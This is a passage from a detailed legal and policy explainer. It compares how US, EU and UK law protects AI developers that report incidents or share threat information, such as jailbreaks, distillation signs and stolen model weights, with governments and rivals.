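**The public** cannot get a report through either state's public records law. New York's exemption also covers copies that its office sends to other government bodies. But a state cannot create exemptions from the federal FOIA, so a copy sent to a federal agency would be protected from disclosure under FOIA only if a federal exemption applied, such as the one for confidential business information.

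Both states can share reports with **other agencies**. California's law expressly allows transfers to the federal government, but officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York officials may consider those risks but do not have to.

Neither law limits what the receiving agency does with a report. If California sent a report to the Commerce Department, Commerce could cite it in an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The 2015 Act would restrict that use only if the state had shared the relevant part as a threat indicator.

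**State enforcers** can use a report against the company that filed it. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, and they can be fined for not following it. A frank report about stolen weights could show that the developer had not followed its framework.

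Private parties cannot sue for a violation of the RAISE Act itself, and only California's attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty. But both laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so an injured person could still sue the developer for negligence. The public-records exemptions apply to requests made to the government, and neither law stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy of an incident report.

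Neither law has a clause preserving **legal privilege**. A developer can argue that it did not waive privilege because the law compelled the disclosure, but that argument fails for anything it did not have to include. The reporting forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so a developer can complete them without including its lawyers' analysis.

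### How do the five routes compare?

| Route | Lawsuits | Public disclosure | Privilege | Regulatory use | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act, DHS channel | Courts must dismiss suits over the sharing | Agencies must withhold | Kept | Barred for lawful activities | Exempt if other companies receive the data |
| 2015 Act, another route | Same for sharing with companies, but usually no shield for direct sharing with federal agencies | Agencies must withhold what they receive | Kept only when sharing with the federal government | Barred for lawful activities once the government has the data | Exempt between companies |
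| PCII | No shield, but no direct use in civil cases without consent | Agencies must withhold | Kept | Barred for "collateral" purposes | No exemption |
| CIRCIA | Courts must dismiss suits based solely on the report, and nobody may use it as evidence | Exempt | Kept | Barred if the information came solely from the report, with an exception | No exemption |
| State AI laws | No protection | Exempt from state records laws | No specific rule | No bar | No exemption |

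The missing antitrust exemptions matter little when a developer reports only to the government, because it is not exchanging information with a competitor. They matter only if the developer sends the same report to rivals, but the 2015 Act would then exempt the sharing of any threat indicators in it from antitrust law.

### What happens if someone copies a developer's weights?

Suppose thieves use an engineer's stolen password to copy the weights of a leading California developer's best model, along with a month of users' conversations. Nobody is injured. The developer is publicly traded and sells to federal agencies. Assume the 2015 Act is still in force, and New York's law and CIRCIA's final rule have taken effect.

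The developer probably owes several disclosures:

- **A report to CISA** within 72 hours, if the final CIRCIA rule keeps the scope of the proposal.
- **A public disclosure to investors** within four business days of deciding that the theft is material to them. This is a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, which Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe as covering the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of an incident.
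- **Notices to users**, if the conversations contain the kinds of personal information that state breach laws protect. All 50 states have such laws, and some also require notice to regulators.

The developer does not yet owe a safety report to California or New York. Investors would learn of the theft before the two state offices responsible for AI safety were entitled to a report about it. If someone later used the stolen model to injure a person, the developer would have to tell New York within 72 hours of learning enough to believe this had happened, and California within 15 days of discovering it.

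The developer can also share information voluntarily. It should send the addresses and methods the thieves used through the DHS channel, and can then warn rival developers. It can submit its security architecture as PCII if the system qualifies as critical infrastructure or a protected system.

The developer should be more careful about reporting early to Cal OES. SB 53's records exemption covers a report of "a critical safety incident", and a theft that injures no one does not qualify. A newspaper could argue that the exemption does not cover a report that the developer was not required to file. Other exemptions might apply, but the developer could avoid much of the problem by sending Cal OES only threat indicators under the 2015 Act, which exempts them from state records laws whether or not anyone was injured.

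### Can someone get the protected facts another way?

Plaintiffs and regulators can often still obtain the facts behind an incident report, because the protections mostly cover the report itself. Suppose hackers stole user conversations from an AI developer that had turned off the second login check on the server storing its model weights. A user suing over the theft could not demand the CIRCIA report disclosing this, but could ask for the server's settings. A state attorney general could also seek the settings in an investigation.

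State reports make it easier to use a developer's admission against it. If the stolen model later injured a user and the developer had repeated its admission in a report to California, the user could ask for the developer's copy of that report. California could also send the report to the FTC, which could then argue that CIRCIA's bar on regulatory use did not apply because the FTC had not learned of the problem "solely" through the CIRCIA report.

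CIRCIA's protection for drafts would not cover a document written for several agencies, so a developer should not write one detailed account for all of them. It should give the states a separate statement that is short and accurate. That statement should still include every fact the states require, since both laws penalise large developers that fail to file a compliant report.

Disclosure to investors is the hardest requirement to reconcile with confidentiality. CISA must withhold its copy of the report from FOIA requesters, but anyone can read the investor filing. The developer can still keep technical details confidential if the filing does not require them.

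### Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

Hoefer points out that the details in a candid incident report, such as what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, can help prevent the next incident but are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection, or credit with regulators, to companies that disclose near misses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says that fear of exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting, and recommends EU aviation rules as a model. Those rules require some reports, remove identifying details, and avoid punishing the people who report.

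The aviation comparison has limits. A pilot who reports an honest mistake needs protection from losing their job, but an injured passenger can still sue the airline. The closest equivalent in AI is protection for an engineer who reports a problem. SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation, but the RAISE Act has no such provision.

Secrecy can also harm people outside the company. The Philadelphia police received the false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, since they could not correct for the error until they knew about it. The public heard about this case because Anthropic chose to disclose it, which another developer might not do.

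Under the state laws, the public will get only annual summaries with identifying details removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries may contain very little information, because only a few companies build frontier models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a trade-off between detail and anonymity, since each category has to be broad enough to contain several reports. If California received only two reports in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the developer.

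California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

The argument about candour best supports keeping a report out of court, and least supports hiding the fact that an incident happened. The state laws do nearly the opposite, since they keep the event from the public but let enforcers and plaintiffs use the report. A better law would bar using the report as evidence, as CIRCIA does, and require the basic facts to be published once the developer had fixed the problem. Publication would prompt some lawsuits, but people with a real injury should be able to find out what caused it.

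On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting in California (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. If legislators extend the reporting duty to near misses, protecting reports from use in court will matter more, because the state will rarely have another way to learn about them.

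## How could Congress change the law to cover AI?

Congress could add AI to the definitions in the 2015 Act, set up separate systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, or protect companies that warn each other about dangers outside computer security. The House has passed a renewal of the Act that would add AI vulnerabilities to the definition of a cyber threat indicator. That would make it legally safer to share jailbreaks, but it would leave unclear whether companies can share signs of distillation and would not protect companies that share evidence of biological misuse.

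The Government Accountability Office (GAO) met for several days with experts from government, industry and academia for its report *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026. Several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for cyber defenders, along with fragmented regulation. The report includes better threat sharing among 16 options for policymakers to choose from. Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts want a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act.

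In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. Each service may have held only part of the evidence, which suggests that AI developers could help by sharing what they have. But the experts were discussing data sharing in general, so their view is weak evidence that the 2015 definitions stop companies from sharing.

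### What would the House renewal bill change?

A small change to the definition of an indicator can have large effects, because the liability shield, the antitrust exemption, the FOIA exemption and the limits on regulators all depend on that definition.

Representatives Andrew Garbarino and Michael McCaul introduced the renewal bill, H.R. 5079, on 2 September 2025. A House committee approved it 25–0 the next day, according to BillTrack50. In June 2026 Representative Morgan Luttrell offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, in a package from the House Armed Services Committee (2026). The House passed the defence bill, including the renewal, 216–212, but the Senate's draft had no matching provision (The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*).

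The original text is in the U.S. Congress' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025). Both that text and Luttrell's version would amend the part of the definition that covers security vulnerabilities to include those affecting any technology on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, "such as artificial intelligence". Both would also cover methods of "compromising" a security control as well as defeating one.

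This would help a company that wants to share a jailbreak that produces malware. But a vulnerability would still have to involve a "security control", a term neither version changes, so a court could still decide that a model's refusal to write malware is a rule about content rather than a security control. That decision would be harder to defend once Congress had written that AI can have security vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that only produces instructions for a biological weapon would still fall outside the definition.

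Referring to a White House list is an odd choice because a President could remove AI from the list without Congress's approval. Companies would then have to argue about whether the new wording still covered AI.

Most of the other AI wording in Luttrell's version concerns the use of AI for defence or the flow of information from the government to companies:

- Companies could use AI to remove personal information before sharing, if the AI is "strictly deployed for cybersecurity purposes". The present Act already allows a "technical capability" for this, so the change mainly removes doubt.
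- Agencies could give one-time access to classified information to people chosen by companies that "own or operate critical infrastructure or artificial intelligence".
- When DHS and the Justice Department update their procedures, they would have to give priority to sending useful indicators quickly to several groups, including owners and operators of AI.
- Sharing an indicator with the government would not waive "intellectual property protection", a broader term than the present "trade secret protection".

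H.R. 5079 originally offered the classified briefings only to critical infrastructure companies. Garbarino added AI the same week, in an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025)). The addition matters to AI developers because the government has not designated AI a critical infrastructure sector.

Luttrell's amendment also has a drafting problem. It would renew the Act by replacing "2025" with "2035" in the end date, but Congress had already changed that year to 2026, so the amendment, read literally, would change nothing. Congress can easily correct this, but if the mistake reached the final law, a company's lawyers would have to argue about whether the Act was in force.

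### Would it be enough to name distillation in the Act?

Neither version of the House bill mentions distillation. In their March 2026 CNAS article, Michaels, Egan and Daniel argue that Congress should "explicitly authorize and protect" sharing signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns, API abuse and coordinated extraction. They also want the Act to explicitly cover defensive techniques and procedures.

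Adding those signs to the list of indicators would not be enough, because the Act also requires a "cybersecurity purpose". If a court thought a distiller had only broken a contract, it could hold that a warning about the distiller had no such purpose. The company would also have to remove personal information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat, which might include the names on the distiller's accounts.

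Congress would therefore have to change the definition of a threat, which the House bill does not do. A new definition could cover anyone who uses jailbreaks, hijacked accounts or false identities to extract a model's capabilities, but leave out customers who use their own names and only break a rule against training competing models. Congress would also need to say whether the exclusion for consumer terms of service still applied, because some distillers use personal subscriptions.

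The Congressional Research Service mentions another approach, writing more general definitions that can cover future technology. Congress would then not have to amend the law for each new kind of attack. But the current definitions are already fairly general, and companies complain that they cannot tell what those definitions cover.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would also create a roundtable of governments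 and AI companies to work on standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

Johnson does not describe any protection from lawsuits in the bill. NIST's definition could still help a company show that it acted reasonably, and Congress could later copy it into the 2015 Act. The limit to four countries would not suit that Act well, because a company that discovers a campaign may not know where the distiller is based.

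Congress is also considering measures against the distillers. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, and calls for trade sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved. The bill was not yet law in mid-November. Penalties might discourage some campaigns, but they do not protect a developer that sends evidence to a rival or an agency. The definition of distillation also needs care. Hansen describes distillation in general as a process that uses false accounts, but developers routinely distil their own models.

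### Should AI incidents have their own reporting system?

In 2024 members of Congress proposed separate systems for AI flaws and incidents. In May Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have updated the government's vulnerability databases to cover AI and created a database of voluntary reports about AI incidents, including near misses. In September Representative Deborah Ross introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have directed NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and to study voluntary incident reporting. The House Science Committee approved Ross's bill, but both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

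These proposals had an advantage over changes to the 2015 Act because a database can accept a report about a strange failure that threatens no computer system. But a database needs staff. NIST already lacks the resources to add detail to every ordinary software flaw it lists, and adding AI flaws without more funding would add to the backlog.

A narrower version is in the current defence bill. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the Department of Defense. MeriTalk reports that the full committee approved a bill that included it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, department staff and contractors would report incidents in which an AI system causes or "could foreseeably" cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or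 performs materially worse.

That definition would cover many near misses that the California and New York laws leave out. But the programme concerns the department's own AI systems. A developer might have to report a jailbreak if the department used the same model, but the programme would not cover most misuse of a public chatbot.

According to CNAS, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for a government-led information sharing and analysis center for AI, and for companies and agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing systems. The government could do much of this without a new statute. But the center's members would still depend on the 2015 Act for protection from lawsuits, so creating the center would not settle what counts as an indicator.

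Congress could also make some sharing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service suggests that cloud providers and security firms, for example, might have to share because they collect threat information from many customers. Large AI developers are in a similar position. A duty to share would reach companies that don't share now, but its scope would still need to be clearly defined so that developers know how to comply.

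### Could Congress protect warnings about other dangers?

In the example of the 400 accounts, one user wrote a plan for a biological weapon. If the AI company closes that account and the user opens a new one with a rival, the first company can give the rival the user's name. But if the Stored Communications Act covers the chatbot, the company may be unable to tell the rival what the user asked, because the Act's emergency exception does not cover disclosures to other companies.

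Congress could close this gap by letting providers share relevant messages with one another when they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. It could also add a liability shield and an antitrust exemption for the warning itself. Neither version of the House bill does any of this. A law about warnings could be far narrower than the antitrust exemption that some AI companies want for jointly slowing development, because each company would still decide for itself what to do with the user.

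Applied to the uncertain items from the 400 accounts, the proposals would have quite different results:

| Data | House renewal bill | Act changed to treat distillation as a threat | New protection for warnings of serious physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt that produced malware | Stronger case for coverage | No change | Covered only if the malware endangers people |
| Query patterns from the distillation accounts | Still arguable | Covered, if the new definition fits the campaign | No change |
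| Account names | Still arguable | Covered if other developers need them to find the distiller | Covered if needed to find the dangerous user |
| Plan for a biological weapon | Outside | Outside | Covered |

No single change in the table would protect everything the company might want to share. The House bill would do the least, but it is the only one of the three that either chamber has passed.

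### Would wider definitions expose users' conversations?

Adding a new kind of indicator would also let companies give the government a new kind of user data without a warrant. Distillers ask a model about code, law and mathematics, as ordinary customers do. If Congress treated distillation as a threat, the Stored Communications Act would no longer prevent a developer from sending officials the prompts it thought necessary to show the pattern. Prosecutors could then use those prompts in a trade secret case. If a filter wrongly flagged a university laboratory that had sent a model thousands of similar test questions, the laboratory's research might end up in a federal database.

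The "necessary" requirement would limit what companies could send, but Congress could be more specific. The law could cover timing, payment links, proxies and the number of accounts, but include the text of a prompt only if it contains a jailbreak. Recipients would still get most of what they need to find a coordinated campaign.

Warnings about physical harm are harder to protect, because the evidence is usually the user's conversation with the AI. If one company wrongly reported a novelist, every large AI company could come to suspect them. Congress should therefore require specific evidence of danger, set a deadline for recipients to delete the messages, and give users a way to challenge mistakes.

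### Would it protect companies' profits?

Supporters of new laws point out that distillation costs developers money. Harrigan told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies, and that rivals can copy them for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. Whitesides gave a safety reason, saying that each month China is delayed gives the United States time to build safeguards. Both may be right, but the 2015 Act exists to protect computer systems and the information on them. If its definition of a threat included every breach of an AI company's terms, a large developer could use a security law to gather evidence against a start-up that trained a competing model.

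Johnson also notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission. The AI companies would be asking Congress to treat unauthorised training as a security threat when it harms them. This is a good reason to base the definition on deception or the defeat of access controls, and to leave disputes about the value of the copied answers to contract and intellectual property law.

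### Should Congress renew the Act first?

New definitions give members of Congress more to disagree about before the present Act expires on 11 December. Daniel wants the Act to cover distillation but told Roll Call that Congress should renew the existing text first. In March, a CNAS article called an unchanged extension a missed opportunity. In May, CNAS (2026) published an argument for a permanent framework that Congress could reform by ordinary amendment.

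The AI wording has not blocked a renewal so far. Garbarino's bill included it and won a unanimous committee vote, while Senator Rand Paul has blocked Senator Gary Peters's bill to extend the Act without changes. Removing the AI clauses would not meet Paul's demand for limits on government pressure over online speech. Adding a definition of distillation would be more controversial, since it could bring privacy groups and developers of open models into the dispute.

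Congress therefore has little reason to drop the vulnerability wording from a long renewal, and good reason to handle distillation in a later bill. Congress has passed three short extensions since the Act first expired, and none updated its definitions for AI, so an expiry date may not force a later debate on distillation.

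## How do the EU and the United Kingdom protect threat sharing?

Neither the EU nor the United Kingdom gives companies general immunity from lawsuits over threat sharing. EU law encourages companies to warn one another and the authorities, and it does not increase a company's liability merely for reporting an incident. UK law lets anyone pass information to the intelligence services without breaching a duty of confidence. Data protection law still applies in both, so a company that shares details about its users needs a reason it could defend to a regulator.

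### What does the NIS2 Directive protect?

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which mostly applies to companies of at least medium size in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing (EUR-Lex, 2022). Each member state writes the directive into its own legislation, so the details vary by country. NIS2 may cover an AI developer that sells access to software on its servers, because that can count as cloud computing. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the laws that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it.

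Article 29, reprinted in RGPD's *Cybersecurity information-sharing arrangements*, requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange cybersecurity information, including information about threats, vulnerabilities, attackers' tactics and near misses. The sharing must aim to prevent, detect, respond to or recover from incidents, or to reduce their impact.

Companies share threat information through "arrangements", which are agreed terms for sharing within a group. Article 29(4) of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022) requires a company covered by NIS2 to tell its regulator when it joins or leaves an arrangement. A company can easily break this rule by accident. In Finland, for example, joining an industry mailing list run by the national cybersecurity centre counts as joining an arrangement, according to *Frequently asked questions* (2026) from Fimea, the country's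 medicines regulator.

Article 29 doesn't override other laws. The directive's introductory text, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, specifies that sharing arrangements should follow EU competition and data protection law. This is the biggest difference from the 2015 Act, which permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

Article 30 of NIS2 covers voluntary reports to the authorities, usually a national computer security incident response team. Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 29 — 30) — Information Sharing* shows that even organisations outside the directive may report significant incidents, threats and near misses. A start-up too small to be covered could report a failed attempt to steal its model weights. Under Article 30, a voluntary report must not create obligations that the company would not otherwise have had, though police can still investigate crimes.

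Under Article 23, the "mere act" of making a mandatory report must not increase the company's liability. If an AI company tells the Irish authorities that thieves copied users' conversations, a user cannot sue over the report itself but can still sue over the poor security that let the thieves in. Article 23 does not require courts to dismiss any lawsuit or exclude the report as evidence. It is unclear whether the rule covers voluntary reports, since Article 30 refers only to the "procedure" in Article 23.

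NIS2 has no general rule that stops regulators from using a report against the company that sent it. Some national laws offer more protection. In Germany, authorities need a company's consent to use its notice of a personal data breach against it in proceedings for a fine.

### When does the GDPR allow sharing?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to more threat data than a US company might expect. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's IP address can be personal data if the website's operator has legal means of identifying the visitor. Sharing a list of attackers' IP addresses may therefore need a legal basis.

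The usual legal basis for sharing personal data is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, on "legitimate interests". The company must have a legitimate interest in sharing the data, the sharing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Under Recital 49, in the regulation's introductory text, network and information security counts as a legitimate interest if the company uses only data that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The introductory text of NIS2 applies the same reasoning to sharing arrangements and mentions IP addresses, domain names and email addresses as data that companies may need to exchange.

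A company has a weaker case for volunteering data to the police. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice accepted network security as a legitimate interest for Meta. But it held that sharing information with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crime is in principle not a legitimate interest for a private company like Meta, because such sharing is unrelated to the company's business. The company would generally need a law requiring the disclosure.

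That ruling is hard to reconcile with recital 50 of the GDPR, which treats reporting possible crimes to the authorities as a legitimate interest. The court was considering Meta's large-scale collection of user data, so a single report about one attack may still be lawful. Unlike Meta, an AI company that has been attacked also has a business reason to call the police. The ruling is a bigger problem for a company that reports users whose crimes are unrelated to its own security.

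Two further rules restrict what a company can share. Article 10 allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. A list of named people described as hackers could break that rule, so a list of addresses and methods is safer. Article 9 requires more than a legitimate interest to share data about subjects such as health, religion and political opinions, which users often mention to chatbots.

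Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People harmed by a violation can also claim compensation, including for distress.

### How far can rivals cooperate under EU competition law?

EU competition law has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat prices, costs, customers and future plans as potentially sensitive. Malware fingerprints are none of these, so exchanging them should carry as little risk as it does in the US.

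AI companies would need to take more care with a shared register of suspect customers. In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), which concerned a register Spanish lenders used to exchange information about borrowers' debts, the Court of Justice held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, users cannot tell which lender supplied the information, and lenders have access on equal terms. Leading AI developers could meet the last two conditions by hiding who reported an account and admitting smaller companies. They would struggle to meet the first condition because few companies build the most capable models.

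As in the US, each developer should decide for itself whether to close an account. The Commission can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking Article 101.

### What must AI developers report to the EU?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

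A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, a developer would probably have to report an incident in which someone used its model to write malware that shut down a power grid, even if the developer's own systems were unharmed. CIRCIA would not normally require such a report.

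The definition does not mention stolen model weights. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, covers such theft. It calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive, to request only what they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. It limits what officials can reveal, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from using a report to investigate the developer. Under a separate EU law, members of the public can request documents from the Commission, which must refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless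 there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Article 78 also offers little protection in court. A new EU product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone with a plausible claim that a defective product injured them can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the developer's own copy of its incident report, though the court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

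A company may have to report the same attack under NIS2, the GDPR and the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed a single reporting point for NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the proposal, companies would not have to use it until 18 months after the law took effect, so in December 2026 they still have to file separately. A single form would save work, but a candid account written for cybersecurity officials could also reach the data protection regulator.

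### What can a company tell UK intelligence services?

Section 19 of the UK's *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* lets any person disclose information to the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) or GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) to help that agency carry out its functions. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so a company can use section 19 to tell the NCSC about a cyberattack.

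Under section 19, a disclosure to the NCSC does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction "however imposed". Those words seem wide enough to cover a promise in a contract, which the 2015 Act leaves in force. If an AI company had promised a business customer never to reveal its prompts, section 19 would give the company a good defence if it sent one to the NCSC. The company would still have to raise that defence in an ordinary lawsuit, because section 19 does not require a court to dismiss the case promptly.

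Section 19 covers more than information about terrorism, despite the Act's name. GCHQ's intelligence gathering must serve national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, or the country's economic well-being in relation to people outside the British Islands, according to a legal text published by GUARDINT. Section 19 also covers GCHQ's role in advising on how to protect information, which is much of the NCSC's work. Staff at HMRC, the tax authority, can hand over information under the section once an intelligence service has given a basic explanation of why it needs it, according to HMRC's internal manual *IDG52500*. A company that receives a request could sensibly ask for the same explanation.

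Section 19 does not authorise a disclosure that breaks data protection law or is prohibited by certain parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main surveillance law. It also protects only disclosures to the three services, so a company that sends the same warning to a rival or the police needs another legal basis.

GCHQ may disclose information it receives when its functions require this, or for criminal proceedings. Members of the public cannot request the information from GCHQ, which is outside the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 23 of that Act also exempts information held by other public bodies if it came from GCHQ or relates to GCHQ, with no public interest test. A company that sends its own report to a regulator may have to rely on weaker exemptions for confidential or commercial information.

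Companies may worry more that the NCSC will pass what they share to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. In a 2023 agreement, the NCSC promised not to pass on a company's confidential information without the company's consent, and the commissioner promised to consider reducing fines for companies that engage with the NCSC. The agreement addresses much the same fear as the 2015 Act's bar on regulatory use, but Parliament has not made it law.

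### How does UK data protection law differ from the EU's?

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made some security sharing easier by creating "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime, protecting national security and responding to emergencies. A company relying on one must show that sharing the data is necessary, but it does not have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it shares.

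An AI company can use the crime ground to report a hacker to the police, which avoids the difficulty that the *Meta* ruling created in the EU. The company can also use this ground to warn a rival if the warning is necessary to prevent a crime. The special rules on health data and criminal offences still apply, so the company may also need to meet a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 before naming a suspect.

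The 2025 Act also lists network security as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest. A company can rely on this when an activity threatens a system but may not be a crime, though it must then weigh its interest in sharing the data against the interests and rights of the people the data is about.

### What would the UK's new cybersecurity bill change?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mostly help regulators and government share information with one another. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Lords defeated the government twice, on regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December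 (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*).

The government policy paper *Information sharing* (2025) describes four changes:

- Cybersecurity regulators could exchange information with other UK public authorities, such as the tax authority and the companies register.
- They could also exchange it with government departments, including to help develop policy.
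- Anyone who wanted to pass the information on for a purpose outside the regulations would need the consent of any business it identified.
- Regulators could give GCHQ lists of registered digital and managed service providers.

None of these changes would protect a company that warns a competitor. The first two would let a company's report reach more officials. The 2015 Act takes almost the opposite approach, encouraging companies to share by restricting what regulators can do. The consent rule protects only against uses that the regulations do not already allow. The changes would take effect two months after the Bill became law.

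The Bill gained some provisions on AI and sharing abroad at the Lords stage. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government planned to restrict international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US. On 19 October, the government also tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, with the details left to later regulations. A week earlier, the AI minister, Narayan, had told Parliament that the government was considering how companies could identify and report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

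The Bill would also require regulated companies to send an initial report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. According to Business Quarter, digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to notify customers probably harmed by the incident. These rules would not create a general reporting duty for AI developers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's regulation of AI.

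### What could the company with 400 accounts share?

Suppose the company that found a state-linked group using 400 accounts offers its model in the EU and the UK and wants to warn rivals and authorities in both.

The company can share **the malware and the attackers' addresses** with little difficulty. Sharing them serves network security, which both versions of the GDPR recognise, and raises little concern under competition law. The company could send them to a national response team in the EU and to the NCSC. It should remove a victim's details from the malware if others can recognise the file without them.

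**The signs of distillation** raise fewer questions of definition than in the US, where the company must show that distillation is a cybersecurity threat. If a description of query patterns doesn't identify anyone, the GDPR does not apply to it. The company still has to comply with its customer contracts and competition law. A British developer might be able to use section 19 to report distillation by a foreign rival, because GCHQ's interests include economic well-being, but an American developer would find it harder to show that its loss affects the UK's economy.

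The company should ask whether each recipient needs the account names, as it would in the US. If it names a customer whose account the group hijacked, that customer could complain to a regulator or sue.

**The biological weapon plan**, which falls outside the 2015 Act, is among the easiest items to report in the UK. It concerns national security, so the company can send it to MI5 or GCHQ under section 19 and rely on a recognised legitimate interest to share the personal data. In the EU, the company may have a duty to report it, because Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, but the GDPR separately allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life.

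### How do the three systems compare?

| | US (2015 Act) | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must dismiss suits over qualifying sharing | Reporting an incident does not itself increase liability | Telling the intelligence services does not breach confidence |
| Privacy law | Gives way for threat indicators | Applies in full | Applies, with easier rules for crime and national security |
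| Competition law | Exempts qualifying exchanges | No exemption | No exemption |
| Use by regulators | Barred for lawful activities | No general bar | No general bar, but the NCSC has agreed to seek consent |
| End date | 11 December 2026 | None | None |

The US gives companies the strongest protection from lawsuits, but only for data that meet the Act's definitions and only while Congress keeps renewing it. The European protections are weaker but cover a wider range of dangers. A US company planning for a lapse on 11 December could learn from European companies, which already share threat data without immunity by recording why each disclosure is necessary and removing unnecessary data.

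### Must a global company follow the strictest law?

No rule requires a company to apply the strictest law everywhere. The GDPR applies to what a company does through its offices in the EU, and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. The UK's version works the same way. A US developer could therefore apply European rules to accounts in Europe and US rules to the rest.

In an emergency, the company may not be able to separate US, UK and EU data. The 400 accounts might include hijacked ones belonging to customers in Ohio, Leeds and Lyon, and the group may have hidden where it was connecting from. The company would then do best to prepare one warning that meets all three sets of rules, which takes little extra work for addresses and malware.

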